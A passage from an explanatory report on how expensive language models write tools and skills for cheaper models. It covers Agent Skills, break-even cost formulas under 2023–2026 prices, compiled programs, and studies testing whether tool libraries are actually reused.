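Claude Sonnet 4 then rewrote each tool in a general form, turning up to three details of the original question into parameters (inputs the user can change). It grouped the rewritten tools by what they do and merged each group into one tool. In one example, the teacher had written a tool that finds bright areas in a brain scan and another that analyses the left half of the brain. The merged tool takes the region, the type of analysis and the brightness thresholds as parameters, so it can also examine the right half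 or the whole brain.

The finished box for PathVQA, a set of questions about images of diseased tissue, contained nine tools. The box for SLAKE, which asks about X-rays and other scans, contained thirteen. The box for the Game of 24, a puzzle in which players combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24, contained only one. Qiu and colleagues gave each benchmark's whole box to agents running on three cheaper models, without retraining the models.

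| Percent correct, without tools → with tools | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PathVQA | 45.7 → 52.7 | 53.0 → 55.3 | 46.7 → 50.0 | 52 |
| SLAKE | 61.0 → 68.3 | 61.0 → 67.7 | 49.3 → 59.3 | 66 |
| Game of 24 | 34.3 → 82.7 | 72.7 → 79.7 | 21.7 → 64.0 | 99 |

All nine scores went up, but by very different amounts. The Game of 24 is as well suited to code as the puzzles in LATM were. Four numbers can be put in 24 orders, with 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 choices of three operations and five ways to place the brackets, so there are at most 7,680 expressions. A program can try them all in an instant. People and language models can easily miss the solution for 3, 3, 8 and 8, which is 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3).

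All three small models called the tool on every puzzle, but they scored 64.0%, 79.7% and 82.7%, well below the teacher's 99%. The small models' errors must therefore come from the tool itself, the numbers they gave it or what they did with the result.

The evidence for a benefit is weaker on the medical questions. Gains on PathVQA ranged from 2.3 to 7.0 points, while scores varied by roughly 1 to 4 points between runs of the same model. Qwen3-8B had scored 53.0% without tools, one point more than the teacher, so the teacher may not have had much to pass on. Gains on SLAKE were larger, at 6.7 to 10.0 points. Using the tools more often did not reliably bring a larger gain. On SLAKE, Qwen3-8B called at least one tool on 94.7% of questions and gained 6.7 points, while Llama-3.1-8B did so on 57.0% and gained 10.0.

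Qiu and colleagues also compared the teacher's box of tools with ready-made tools from another framework, OctoTools. Averaged over the three small models, the teacher's tools were slightly better on PathVQA (52.7% to 51.3%) and clearly better on SLAKE (65.1% to 57.7%) and the Game of 24 (75.5% to 48%). But Qiu and colleagues say they tested the small models "on the same dataset" that the teacher used to make its tools, which may mean the same 100 questions. If so, the scores are little evidence of how well the tools would work on new questions.

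The problem is clearer in an earlier experiment with Alita, another agent that writes its own MCP tools. Alita ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o and made tools while working through GAIA, a benchmark of everyday research questions. A simpler agent running on GPT-4o-mini then answered GAIA questions with and without those tools, and the tools raised its score from 21.8% to 29.1%. On the 26 hardest questions, its score rose from 3.8% to 11.5%, or from one right answer to three. Since the tools came from work on the same benchmark, the experiment shows that a weaker model can use them, but not how well they work on other questions. GPT-4o-mini also reached 43.6% when it ran inside Alita and made its own tools. This suggests that an agent's design can matter more than tools from a stronger model, though it doesn't show that GPT-4o-mini's own tools were better, because the two agents differ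 in other ways.

### Skills written in prose

Code is a poor way to pass on how to review a colleague's work, because the right approach depends on the work. A skill can contain general directions as well as exact instructions. Anthropic's guide for skill authors recommends general directions for tasks like reviewing, and exact instructions for tasks like migrating a database, where the steps must run in a fixed order.

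Anthropic published its format for skills on 16 October 2025. A skill is a folder that holds at least one file, called SKILL.md (Anthropic, *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills*, 2025). The file begins with a name and a description, followed by instructions in ordinary language. The folder can also hold scripts, reference documents and templates.

An agent reads the skill folder in stages. At startup, it sees only the name and description of each installed skill. If a request seems to match one, the agent reads that skill's full SKILL.md, and it opens other files only when the instructions direct it to. This keeps most of the material out of the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. Gemini CLI's *Agent Skill best practices*, a guide for Google's command-line agent, puts each skill's name and description at about 100 words and its instructions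 at no more than 5,000. An agent with 50 skills would then load about 5,000 words of skill text at startup instead of up to 250,000.

Anthropic's example is a skill for PDF files. When someone asks Claude to fill in a form, Claude recognises the request from the skill's description and reads SKILL.md, which refers to a separate file, forms.md, for form instructions. The skill also includes a Python script that lists every field in a PDF form. Claude can run the script without reading the code or the PDF into its context window. The skill therefore combines a finished program with written instructions that explain when to use it.

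*A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the difference between tools and skills in similar terms. A tool makes an operation available, and a skill adds when to use it, the order of the steps, what to do if one fails and how to tell that the job is done. Zhou and colleagues note that skills combining documents with code are the hardest to maintain, because the two have to stay consistent. If someone changes the script's inputs but not the instructions, the agent will follow outdated instructions.

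An agent decides whether to open a skill from its description alone, so a vague description can leave good instructions unused. *Improving skill-creator* reports that after Anthropic tuned its own document skills, five of six public skills opened more reliably. The problem grows with the number of skills. In *SkillNet*, Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested a range of frontier models and found that they still had limited ability to pick the right skills from a large collection and to combine several.

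Instructions can also include steps that made sense only for the agent that wrote them. Luo and colleagues give the example of two agents that record handing work to each other as part of a procedure, a step that doesn't help a single agent following the procedure later. Instructions may also leave out the conditions under which an action applies, and an action that helps in one situation can do damage in another.

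One remedy is to write the skill to address the weaker model's mistakes. In SKILL-KD, a method that Luo and colleagues cover, the system compares the weak model's failed attempt at a task with a strong model's attempt at the same task. It turns the useful difference into an addition to the skill, then has the weak model try again. If the addition does not help, the system revises it. Success on the retry does not show that the addition is harmless on other tasks, so Luo and colleagues suggest trying a similar task too.

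### How a skill gets from an expensive model to a cheap one

Anthropic released the format as an open standard on 18 December 2025. In *Agent Skills*, the programmer and blogger Willison (2025) called the specification "deliciously tiny" and said it leaves a lot undefined. A short specification is easy to adopt. Willison noted the next day that the standard's website already listed several coding tools, including Cursor, GitHub and VS Code. On 20 December he added that OpenAI had included skills in the documentation for Codex, its coding agent. Google uses the format in Gemini CLI, and Google Cloud has a registry that reads the name and description from SKILL.md.

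The gaps in the specification mean that a skill may not behave the same way everywhere. One optional field lists tools that the agent may use without asking, but Agent Skills, the standard's documentation, marks it as experimental. Another optional field states what a skill needs to run, such as a particular product, installed software or network access, but a script that works on its author's computer can still fail on someone else's.

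Even so, sharing a skill now mostly means copying a folder. The instructions are plain text, so a cheap model can read them in any product that supports the format. Zhou and colleagues list five public platforms, the smallest with 40,000 skills and the largest with more than 700,000.

Strong models can write skills as well as use them. Anthropic advises people to work through a task with Claude and then ask it to record what worked and which mistakes to avoid. In January 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used this approach to pass knowledge from Claude Opus 4.5, then one of Anthropic's strongest models, to cheaper ones (*We got Claude to teach open models how to write CUDA kernels!*, 2026). The task was writing CUDA kernels, which are small programs that run on Nvidia graphics chips. Making one fast requires detailed knowledge of the chip.

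Opus 4.5 needed people to give it instructions, check its work and add links to documentation until it had built a working kernel. They saved a record of the session, and a model turned that record into a skill. An example skill in the post is about 520 tokens long and includes facts such as the version number that programmers must specify for Nvidia's H100 chip. Finding such facts in the documentation could take hours, and a smaller model may not know where to look.

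Hugging Face then copied the skill to other models and used a tool called upskill to run each with and without it. A strong model had also written the test questions, and some of the sample tests only check whether an answer contains a particular string, such as "9.0". Passing such a test can show that a model has picked up a fact from the skill, but not that the kernel it writes is correct or fast.

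The skill helped some of the open models but not others, and some used more tokens with it. Opus 4.5 itself became no more accurate and used more tokens, so Hugging Face advises against giving it this skill. Anthropic's guide also warns that instructions that work perfectly for Opus may need more detail for the smaller Haiku, and recommends testing a skill on every model that will use it.

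## When does the division of labour save money?

Making a tool costs money once, and each use of it then saves a little compared with asking the strong model. The break-even count is the number of uses after which those savings have covered the cost of making the tool. It depends on three amounts:

- M, the cost of making the tool
- s, the cost of one case when the strong model handles it alone
- u, the cost of one case when the weak model handles it with the tool

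For n cases, the strong model alone costs ns, while the tool costs M + nu. The two are equal when

n = M / (s − u).

In 2023 a GPT-4 call cost a little over 15 times as much as a GPT-3.5 Turbo call. If prompts and answers are equally long, and one unit is the cost of a GPT-3.5 Turbo call, then u = 1 and s = 15, so the tool saves 14 units per case. Suppose GPT-4 needs three calls to make the tool: one to write the function, one to write the tests and one to fix a mistake. Then M is 45, and since 45 / 14 is about 3.2, the tool pays for itself by the fourth case. If GPT-4 needs seven calls, M is 105 and the tool pays for itself by the eighth. Over the 240 test questions in each LATM task, GPT-4 alone would cost 3,600 units, while making and using the tool would cost 285 units with three making calls and 345 with seven.

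Cai and colleagues give no such count. They say the cost grows as nC for the strong model alone and as nc + C with the tool, where C is the price of a strong call and c the price of a weak one. This is accurate for large n but leaves out the number of calls the tool maker needs.

If making the tool takes k calls to the strong model, and each costs r times as much as a call to the weaker model, the break-even count is kr / (r − 1). This is always more than k, but only slightly more when r is large. Once r is above ten or so, using an even cheaper model hardly lowers the break-even count, and the number of calls needed to make the tool matters far more.

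### The cost of mistakes

A wrong answer costs something too. Let L be the loss from one error, e_s the strong model's error rate and e_u the error rate of the weak model with the tool. The break-even count becomes

n = M / ((s − u) + L(e_s − e_u)).

If the bottom of this fraction is zero or negative, the tool never pays, however often people use it.

The cost of errors can easily exceed the saving on calls. On the meeting problem, GPT-4 alone was wrong 44.4% of the time and GPT-3.5 Turbo with the tool was never wrong, so the tool would have been worth making even if it cost as much to run as GPT-4. On logical deduction, GPT-3.5 Turbo with the tool made 9.1 percentage points more errors than GPT-4 alone. It saved 14 units per case, so it loses money if an error costs more than 14 / 0.091, or about 154 units, which is roughly ten GPT-4 calls. At the late-2026 prices of Claude Fable 5.2 and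 Claude Haiku 5.5, the same gap in accuracy would cancel the saving once an error cost about 17 cents, which is less than the cost of most mistakes that a person has to notice and correct.

### Costs that the simple formula leaves out

A call with 1,000 tokens in and 200 out costs 1.6 cents on Fable 5.2 and 0.02 cents on Haiku 5.5. Making a tool takes longer prompts and answers than using one. If it takes three calls to Fable 5.2, each with 3,000 tokens in and 1,500 out, the tool costs about 25 cents to make and pays for itself by the sixteenth case. Several other costs raise that number.

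The first is the text of the tool, which LATM put into every prompt. If that made each weak call five times as expensive, a tool made in three calls would pay for itself by the fifth case instead of the fourth. If it made each call fifteen times as expensive, the tool would never pay for itself. A schema alone is much shorter, but Anthropic bills it as input and adds 286 tokens of instructions to a typical Haiku 5.5 request that includes tools, according to its *Pricing*. The model also needs a second call to read the result. With a schema of 200 tokens, the tool user would take in about 3,100 tokens per case instead of 1,000. Its cost would double to about 0.04 cents, still small next to 1.6 cents.

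Prompt caching, a discount on text repeated from one call to the next, reduces this cost but also narrows the price gap between the models. Anthropic charges $0.01 per million cached tokens on Haiku 5.5 and $0.20 on Fable 5.2, so Fable costs 20 times as much as Haiku on repeated text, instead of 80 times.

Running the function may cost more than the model call. Anthropic's code execution service gives each organisation 1,550 free hours a month, then charges $0.05 an hour with a five-minute minimum. If every case started a new session, the free hours would cover 18,600 cases. Each further case would cost about 0.4 cents, ten times the cost of the tool user. Developers can avoid most of this cost by reusing a session or running the function on their own computers.

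Failed attempts to make a tool also cost money. GPT-4 produced a working meeting function in three out of five attempts, so a working tool would take 1.67 attempts on average. At three calls per attempt, that is five calls, which moves break-even from the fourth case to the sixth. The real figure is probably higher, since a failed attempt uses up all its retries.

The solved examples may cost nothing extra. If the strong model answers the first six requests well enough for its answers to serve as the examples, those requests cost what they would have cost anyway, and the weaker model can start using the tool on the seventh. If a person has to supply the answers, that can cost more than all the model use combined. Having a person review the code costs even more.

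| Costs included (each row adds to the one above) | Break-even |
|---|---|
| Three making calls to Fable 5.2 | 16th case |
| Schema, tool instructions and a second call per case | 17th case |
| Six examples solved by a person, at $1 each | about 400 cases |
| Half an hour of review by a programmer, at $80 an hour | about 3,000 cases |

The wages in this table are only illustrative, but most changes to them would not alter the order of magnitude. Once a person takes part in making the tool, the 25 cents for the three making calls hardly affects the break-even count. The strong model's price per case still matters a great deal, because that is what the tool saves.

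Repairs add a cost for as long as the tool is in use. If a repair costs R and the tool breaks once every m cases, repairs add R / m to the cost of each case. A $40 repair every 1,000 cases adds 4 cents per case, so the tool would lose money when the strong model could handle each case for 1.6 cents. A repair that a model makes by itself for 25 cents would be affordable even if the tool broke every 20 cases.

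The dispatcher reads every request, including those with no matching tool. If a share h of requests match a tool and dispatching costs d per request, the average saving per request is h(s − u) − d. If dispatching costs the same as one weak call and the price ratio is 15, at least 7% of requests must match a tool just to pay for the dispatcher. Real requests may or may not repeat that often.

### Programs that need no model once written

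If a finished program runs without a model, u is close to zero and the break-even count becomes M / s. *Compiled AI* (Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested this case on 400 tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark where a model must choose the right function for a request and fill in its inputs. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a short function inside a ready-made template, and ordinary software ran it from then on.

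Writing the function took 9,600 tokens, while Opus 4.5 used 552 to handle a request directly. The function therefore uses fewer tokens in total from the eighteenth request onward. By 1,000 requests, handling them directly takes 57 times as many tokens. The function also answered in 4.5 milliseconds, compared with about two seconds for the model.

Trooskens and colleagues estimate that a million requests a month would cost $22,000 with the model and $555 with the programs, including $500 for servers in each case. The estimate is too favourable to the programs because it assumes that Opus 4.5 costs $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, which Anthropic lists only for the older Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. Opus 4.5 cost $5 and $25. These prices reduce the model's bill to about $7,700 and the ratio between the two bills from 40 to about 15.

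Sixteen of the 400 functions also failed an accuracy check and would never have gone into use. If their tasks made up 4% of the traffic and the strong model handled them, they would add almost $290 a month to the corrected bill of $518. The programs would still be nearly ten times cheaper, but over a third of the bill would come from that 4% of requests.

The second test used 5,680 invoices with poor scans and many different layouts. A program that only matched text patterns correctly extracted 20.3% of the key fields, such as the date and the total, while Opus 4.5 correctly extracted 80.0%. The program costs almost nothing to run, but the formula also includes the cost of errors. If a direct answer costs 2 cents per field, the program is the worse choice once a wrong field costs more than about 3 cents.

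Trooskens and colleagues then set the order of the steps in fixed code and called the model only to read the fields. This version matched the model's 80.0% and took a median of 2.7 seconds per invoice, compared with 6.3. They do not report how many tokens it used, so its break-even count is unknown.

*Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization* (Lwin and Kumar, 2026) measures how much fixing the order of steps saves when translating programs from COBOL, an old business language, into Python. In one version, ordinary code decided when to edit, check, test and retry, while in the other the model decided. Both versions used the same models, prompts and tools.

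On the more complex programs, a successful translation took 1.75 to 2.25 million tokens when the model was in control and 400,000 to 700,000 when the steps were fixed. In both versions, the translated programs gave the correct output on 96% to 97% of tests. However, the model-controlled version was slightly more likely to produce a program that passed every test, by 1.6 to 3.4 percentage points depending on the model.

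For programs that read and write files in sequence, Lwin and Kumar estimate that each translation costs about $40 with fixed steps and over $140 without them. The ratio agrees with the token counts, but the dollar amounts look too high. Even if all 2.25 million tokens were output from Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most expensive of the three models tested, they would cost about $34.

### Repeated tasks on websites

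Web agents are expensive to run because they reread the page at every step. In *Agentic Compilation*, Chundru (2026) considers an agent that copies five pieces of information from each of 500 business profiles. If each profile takes five steps and the agent reads a 20,000-token page at each step, it makes 2,500 calls and reads 50 million tokens. Chundru estimates that this would cost $150, or $15 if caching cut the cost by 90%.

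Alternatively, a model can look at the site once and write a plan that a simple program can follow. First, ordinary code strips scripts, images and hidden elements from the page, which removes up to 85% of the text. The model then writes the whole plan in one call, including which parts of the page to read and how to move to the next page. A person checks the plan, and the program carries it out in the browser.

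One such call cost 9.2 cents with Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.2 cents with Qwen3 Coder Next, the cheapest of the five models in the main comparison. The ordinary agent costs an estimated 30 cents per profile, so even the Opus plan pays for itself on the first profile. Compared with the agent with caching, it pays for itself on the fourth. The usual rule that a tool needs several uses to pay for itself does not hold here because writing the plan takes one call, while handling a single profile takes five.

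The comparison somewhat favours the planner, which reads a shortened page while the agent reads full ones. If the agent's pages were also 85% shorter, its cost would fall to $22.50, or 4.5 cents per profile, and the expensive plan would pay for itself by the third profile. The human check changes the result more. Five minutes at $30 an hour costs $2.50, which moves break-even to the ninth profile against the $150 agent and to about the 87th against the agent with caching.

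The most expensive planner costs 9 cents more than the least expensive, a trivial difference over 500 profiles. It makes sense to pay for the model most likely to write a working plan, especially since a person has to deal with the failures. In Chundru's tests, 46 of 50 plans for extracting data were usable, as were 8 of 10 for filling in forms and 47 of 50 for identifying the software behind a website. Usable plans gave the right result 95% to 98% of the time.

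If a page changes and the program cannot find an element, it stops. A person can then correct the plan. The design also allows a model to find the element again without replanning the rest. The long-run cost therefore depends on how often websites change. Chundru argues that major redesigns happen only once or twice a year, but has no measurements over time to support this.

### Turning agent work into fixed code, and back again

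A company can also wait to see which jobs recur before it pays for any tools. *Progressive Crystallization* (Malik, 2026) describes a system at Microsoft that does this for faults in a large cloud network. The system handles tens of thousands of incidents a month, each in one of three ways.

| How the system handles an incident | Tokens per run | Requirements for moving to the next row |
|---|---|---|
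| An agent investigates, and a person approves any changes | 10,000–50,000 | 10 successful runs, at least 90% with the same sequence of actions; no safety violations and no recent human override; all tests passed |
| Fixed steps, with a model only for interpreting or classifying information | 1,000–5,000 | 50 successful runs; at least 99% consistent classifications; a rule that covers every input seen so far; all tests passed without the model; human review |
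| Fixed code with no model | 0 | – |

A new kind of incident always goes to the agent. When the agent succeeds, the system turns the record of its actions into a template by replacing details such as device names with inputs and marking where the agent chose between possible actions. After enough successful runs, the system replaces the decisions the agent made consistently with rules and generates tests from the earlier runs. Discovering the procedure adds little cost because the agent has to resolve those early incidents anyway.

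The system also automatically moves a procedure back up the table if it fails, violates a safety rule or no longer passes its tests. In one case, a firmware update changed the format of a command's output, and the fixed code could no longer read it. The system went back to the version with a model, which could interpret the new format. After a series of successful runs, the procedure became fixed code again. A failure of this kind temporarily uses a few thousand tokens per incident instead of requiring an urgent repair by a programmer. However, the system has to detect the failure first, so code that misreads the new format without raising an error might stay in use.

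At launch, the agent handled essentially every incident. Eight months later, fixed code handled about 45%, the mixed version 30% and the agent 25%. The cost per incident had fallen by more than 70% while the number of incidents had roughly doubled, so the total bill must have fallen by more than 40%.

The token ranges are consistent with this. At the midpoint of each range, the average falls from 30,000 tokens per incident to 0.25 × 30,000 + 0.30 × 3,000 = 8,400, a reduction of 72%. Most of the saving comes from the first promotion. If all the fixed code had stayed in the mixed version, the average would be 9,750 tokens, a reduction of 67.5%. Removing the last model call therefore saves little money, and the better reason for it is that fixed code behaves the same way every time.

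Malik notes that these are observations from one organisation, not a controlled comparison. Falling model prices may explain some of the reduction, and the figures exclude the cost of building the system and of the human reviews.

### What 2026 prices change

The price gap between large and small models has widened sharply at two of the three big American providers. Anthropic's small model, Haiku 5.5, costs a tenth as much as its predecessor, Haiku 4.5, which costs $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens (Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing*). In July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of its small GPT-5.6 Luna by about 80%, three weeks after launch, and left the price of its largest model unchanged (Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices*, 2026). By the autumn, OpenAI listed GPT-6 Astra at $10 and $50, 100 times the price of GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 and $0.50. The ratio fell to 80 in November,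 when GPT-6.2 Astra came out at $8 and $40 (Hardwareluxx's *GPT-6.2 Astra und Sol*).

Google's prices are much closer together. Willison lists Gemini 4 Carbon at $4 and $20 from 1 December 2026, and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, the cheapest model in the family, at $1.50 and $7.50.

| Tool maker and tool user | Price ratio | Break-even, three making calls | Break-even, seven making calls | Saving per case after that |
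|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | 15 | 4th case | 8th case | 93.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Haiku 5.5 | 80 | 4th case | 8th case | 98.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | 40 | 4th case | 8th case | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Luna | 80 | 4th case | 8th case | 98.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon and Hydrogen | 2.7 | 5th case | 12th case | 62.5% |

These figures again assume equally long prompts and answers. When the price gap is narrow, longer prompts for the tool user can remove much of the saving. In the earlier example, the tool user took in 3,100 tokens per case and the strong model 1,000. With those token counts, Hydrogen would save only 23% compared with Carbon, and the tool would pay for itself by the 69th case instead of the 17th. Even with equally long prompts, if dispatching cost as much as one call to Hydrogen, 60% of requests would have to match a tool to cover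 the cost of dispatching.

The tool may also need to be compared with a newer, cheaper model instead of the strong one. Hardwareluxx reports that OpenAI puts GPT-6.2 Sol, its mid-priced model, within half a point of GPT-6 Astra on a programming benchmark at about a fifth of the cost, when Astra was only about two months old. Business Today's *OpenAI expands GPT 6 lineup with Sol and Luna models* reports a similar result for the earlier GPT-6 Sol, which beat Claude Opus 5 on a test of business workflows at 9% of the cost per task. If a new model does the job for a fifth of the price, s falls from 1.6 cents to about 0.3, and a tool that cost $40 to review needs around 14,000 uses to pay for itself instead of 2,600.

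Falling prices also reduce the future savings from existing tools. Trooskens and colleagues put the fall at roughly tenfold per year. If that continued steadily and the number of cases stayed the same, a tool's total future savings would equal 1 / ln 10, or about 0.43, of a year's savings at today's prices. A tool that needs more than about five months to pay for itself at today's prices would then never do so. A tool with $40 of review would need about 16 cases a day to pay for itself. Trooskens and colleagues argue that companies' use of models is growing even faster than prices are falling, which would make tools more valuable over time. That growth helps a tool only if the kind of request it handles becomes more common.

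Finally, the small model may become good enough to do the job alone. Its own price is already very low, but a tool can still save money if it replaces a lot of reasoning. The small model that Tam, Lin and colleagues tested wrote 174 tokens per question with tools and 3,206 without. At Haiku 5.5's output price, that saves 0.15 cents per question, so a tool that cost 25 cents to make would pay for itself after about 170 questions. Adding $40 of review would raise that to more than 26,000 questions.

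## Are the tools reused often enough to matter?

The break-even count holds only if enough cases of the same kind turn up after the strong model has written a tool. Some tools are used only once, so the savings from the others have to cover their cost. The earlier tool cost 25 cents to make and paid for itself by the 16th case. If a strong model makes ten such tools and the weaker model keeps using only two, the savings from those two must cover about $2.50, which takes about 160 cases, or 80 each. In general, if a share q of the tools is used regularly, each of those needs 1/q times the usual number of cases to break even.

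Human review makes unused tools much more expensive. At $40 of review per tool, each of the two would need about 13,000 uses to break even, instead of 2,600. Reviewing only the tools that are reused would avoid most of this cost, but their first uses would go unchecked.

### Two libraries for mathematics

Two systems for solving maths problems reportedly became more accurate by using libraries of tools that language models built for themselves. These systems show whether a tool made for one problem helps with another, but not how much a cheaper tool user would save, because in both the same model makes and uses the tools.

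In *TroVE* (Wang, Neubig and Fried, 2024), CodeLlama, a small open model, answers a stream of questions by writing Python programs. It writes 15 programs for each question. Five use functions from the library, five create a new function and five do neither. The system runs them all, discards those that crash and takes the most common answer. It then picks the program that reaches this answer with the fewest operations. If that program created a function, the system adds the function to the library.

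Every 200 questions, TroVE deletes functions that it has used fewer than ½ log₁₀ n times, where n is the number of questions so far. After 1,000 questions the threshold is 1.5, so a function needs at least two uses to stay. This kept the libraries to about ten functions or fewer. On 3,201 competition problems from the MATH dataset, TroVE scored 20%, compared with 12% for the same model writing plain programs.

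*LEGO-Prover* (2023) describes a system that writes formal proofs, which a program called Isabelle can check. Its tools are lemmas, small proved statements used as steps in larger proofs. One part, the prover, breaks a problem into steps, lists lemmas that might help, retrieves similar ones from a library and writes a proof. Another, the evolver, tries to prove the listed lemmas and rewrites old ones in more general forms. The library grew to 22,532 lemmas. Given 50 attempts per problem, the system solved 50.4% of 244 competition problems with the library and 47.1% without it, a difference of about eight problems.

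Retrieved lemmas helped with 24% of the 135 problems whose proofs the researchers inspected, and in about half of those cases the prover copied a lemma directly. But a lemma that helps with only one problem is a step in that problem's proof rather than a reusable tool.

### Counting second uses

Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024), in *Library Learning Doesn't*, counted one reuse for each solution a tool appeared in after the first. For LEGO-Prover, they searched the published logs of 495 successful proofs. In the final attempts that produced these proofs, the prover received 1,233 lemmas, about 6% of the library. One lemma appeared word for word in two proofs, and none appeared in three.

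Since the prover might have reworded a lemma, the researchers also searched for lemmas by name. Six names appeared in a second proof and none in a third. This looser test can overcount, because a model can keep a lemma's name but change its contents. In one case, a retrieved lemma called `algebra_1_generalized` was about (a + b)² for natural numbers, while the lemma of that name in the finished proof multiplied out (a − b)(a + c) for real numbers.

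TroVE's logs were not public, so Berlot-Attwell and colleagues reran the system. After all 3,201 questions, its libraries held 15 functions. Only two of these appeared in later correct solutions, a test for perfect squares once and a test for prime numbers twice. That is about one reuse per thousand questions. They did not count import lines such as "import math", because a model can write those without a library.

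The problems may partly explain the lack of reuse. After looking through MATH, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspect that its questions are too varied for tools to be reused, and that standard Python packages already contain what the questions have in common. Their counts therefore show that these systems did not reuse tools on these problems, but they don't establish that language models are incapable of doing so.

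### Where did the higher scores come from?

Berlot-Attwell and colleagues tested whether reuse matters by switching it off and leaving the rest of each system unchanged. In TroVE, they removed the attempts that draw on the library but kept the total at 15 attempts. Accuracy rose from 25.8% to 29.0% on number theory. It also rose in two of the other three subjects they tested and fell slightly in geometry. They attribute TroVE's original gain mainly to taking a majority vote over many attempts.

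In one test of LEGO-Prover, every problem had its own library, so no lemma could pass from one problem to another. In each of two runs on 12 problems, this version solved one problem fewer than the original. The test is too small to show whether sharing lemmas helps, because the library's reported benefit was 3.3 percentage points, which is less than half a problem in 12.

The evidence on TroVE is stronger. In *A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH*, Sesterhenn, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues (2025) gave the plain method 15 attempts per question, as many as TroVE, and it scored 24% instead of 12%. TroVE scored 22% in their runs, or 25% after they fixed an error in how its code chose the final answer. The one-point lead is not statistically significant. With a single attempt, the plain method scored 14%, so the original comparison probably gave TroVE 15 attempts and the plain method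 one.

*LLM Library Learning Fails* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2025), a follow-up on LEGO-Prover, used three newer OpenAI models: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and o3-mini. Of 273 successful proofs, 19 contained a retrieved lemma word for word, so the models could copy a lemma when it suited the problem. But no lemma appeared word for word in more than one proof. One lemma's name did appear in a second proof, in a faulty step that the system later replaced.

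Berlot-Attwell and colleagues also looked for inexact reuse by measuring how much of a lemma's text appeared in a proof. Retrieved lemmas resembled at least one proof more closely than lemmas the prover had not seen did. This difference disappeared when the test required a resemblance to two proofs. They conclude that the lemmas were too specific to help with more than one problem.

The library was also expensive. Each LEGO-Prover attempt cost about six times as much as an attempt with Draft-Sketch-Prove, a simpler method without a library, and 14 times as much with o3-mini. On a fifth of the test problems, with GPT-4o and equal numbers of attempts, LEGO-Prover solved 29.3% and Draft-Sketch-Prove 23.1%. With equal budgets, they solved 23.8% and 23.1%. On the full test set, with GPT-4o-mini and equal budgets, LEGO-Prover solved 17.5% and Draft-Sketch-Prove 35.9%.

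Accuracy alone cannot show that a system reuses its tools. A system can score higher because it makes more attempts, and a strong model can do well while ignoring a useless library. A weak model can also fail even when the library is excellent. Better evidence would be a count of the tools that reappear in later correct solutions, and a comparison with the same system that removes only the reuse and keeps the compute the same.

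### Tasks designed to repeat

*SkillCraft* (Chen, Gai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 126 repetitive tasks. One task asks for a report on three cat breeds, with three lookups for each. An agent can make nine separate calls, or write a function that does all three lookups for one breed and call it three times. Harder tasks have more items and more lookups per item.

The eight models tested called each saved function 3.2 to 4.8 times on average. This figure includes the first call, which Berlot-Attwell and colleagues would not have counted as reuse. On tasks that a model completed both with and without saved functions, the functions reduced token use by 11% to 79%. The reduction was largest for GPT-5.2, whose average cost per task fell from $1.77 to $0.43. It also completed 114 of the 126 tasks with saved functions, compared with 109 without them.

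Much of this reuse took place within a single task. On the easy tasks, which have three items each, models called a function 2.3 to 3.0 times, or about once per item. A script written for one task and then discarded can handle that repetition just as well. Chen and colleagues let agents write and run such scripts on 48 tasks.

| Average tokens per task (success rate) | Separate calls | Saved functions | Throwaway scripts |
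|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.72 million (98%) | 0.34 million (90%) | 0.16 million (96%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.18 million (94%) | 0.26 million (90%) | 0.06 million (85%) |

Both models used the fewest tokens with throwaway scripts, although GPT-5.2 also failed more often. So most of the token savings came from doing the work in code. Making that code reusable took extra tokens, which could be recovered only if later tasks reused it.

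Some functions did help with later tasks. Reusing functions from easy tasks reduced token use on the hard version of the same task by 19% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 41% for Gemini 3 Pro. However, these tasks were variants of one another by design, and a company's requests may be less alike.

### Finding the right tool among thousands

A tool can also go unused because the agent does not find it. LATM's dispatcher chose from at most six tools. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) collected 34,198 public skills and tested agents on 84 tasks from SkillsBench, a benchmark with human-written skills for each task. One task, for example, is to identify days of flooding at river stations. Its three skills explain how to download the water levels, where to find the flood thresholds and how to count the days, which is nearly the whole solution.

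| What Claude Opus 4.6 received | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| The task's own skills, with an instruction to load them all | 55.4% |
| The task's own skills, to load or ignore | 51.2% |
| The same skills mixed with distracting ones | 43.5% |
| The results of its own search, with the task's skills in the collection | 40.1% |
| The results of its own search, without the task's skills in the collection | 38.4% |
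| No skills | 35.4% |

The benefit fell from 20 points to 3 as conditions became more realistic. Search caused part of the loss. Even with the best method, in which the agent tried several queries and examined the results, the top five results included only 65.5% of the right skills. Claude also didn't always load useful skills. It loaded all of a task's own skills in 49% of runs when it had a free choice, and in 31% when distracting skills were present. When the collection didn't include the task's own skills, it loaded any skill in only 16% of runs.

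Two other models, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5, did slightly worse with skills from that last collection than with none. The differences were 2.0 and 0.8 points over 252 runs per condition, so they may be due to chance.

Liu and colleagues recovered some of the loss by having the agent attempt the task first and then rewrite the skills it had found. This raised Claude's score from 40.1% to 48.2% when the collection included the task's own skills. But the method requires an extra attempt at every task, which offsets much of the effort a ready-made skill should save.

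Public skills can still help with more general work. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, searching the same collection raised Claude's score from 57.7% to 61.4%. In *SkillRet* (2026), a study of search among 16,129 public skills, retrieved skills reduced costs on Terminal-Bench by 10% without lowering the success rate, a much smaller saving than on SkillCraft's repetitive tasks.

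### Which work repeats enough?

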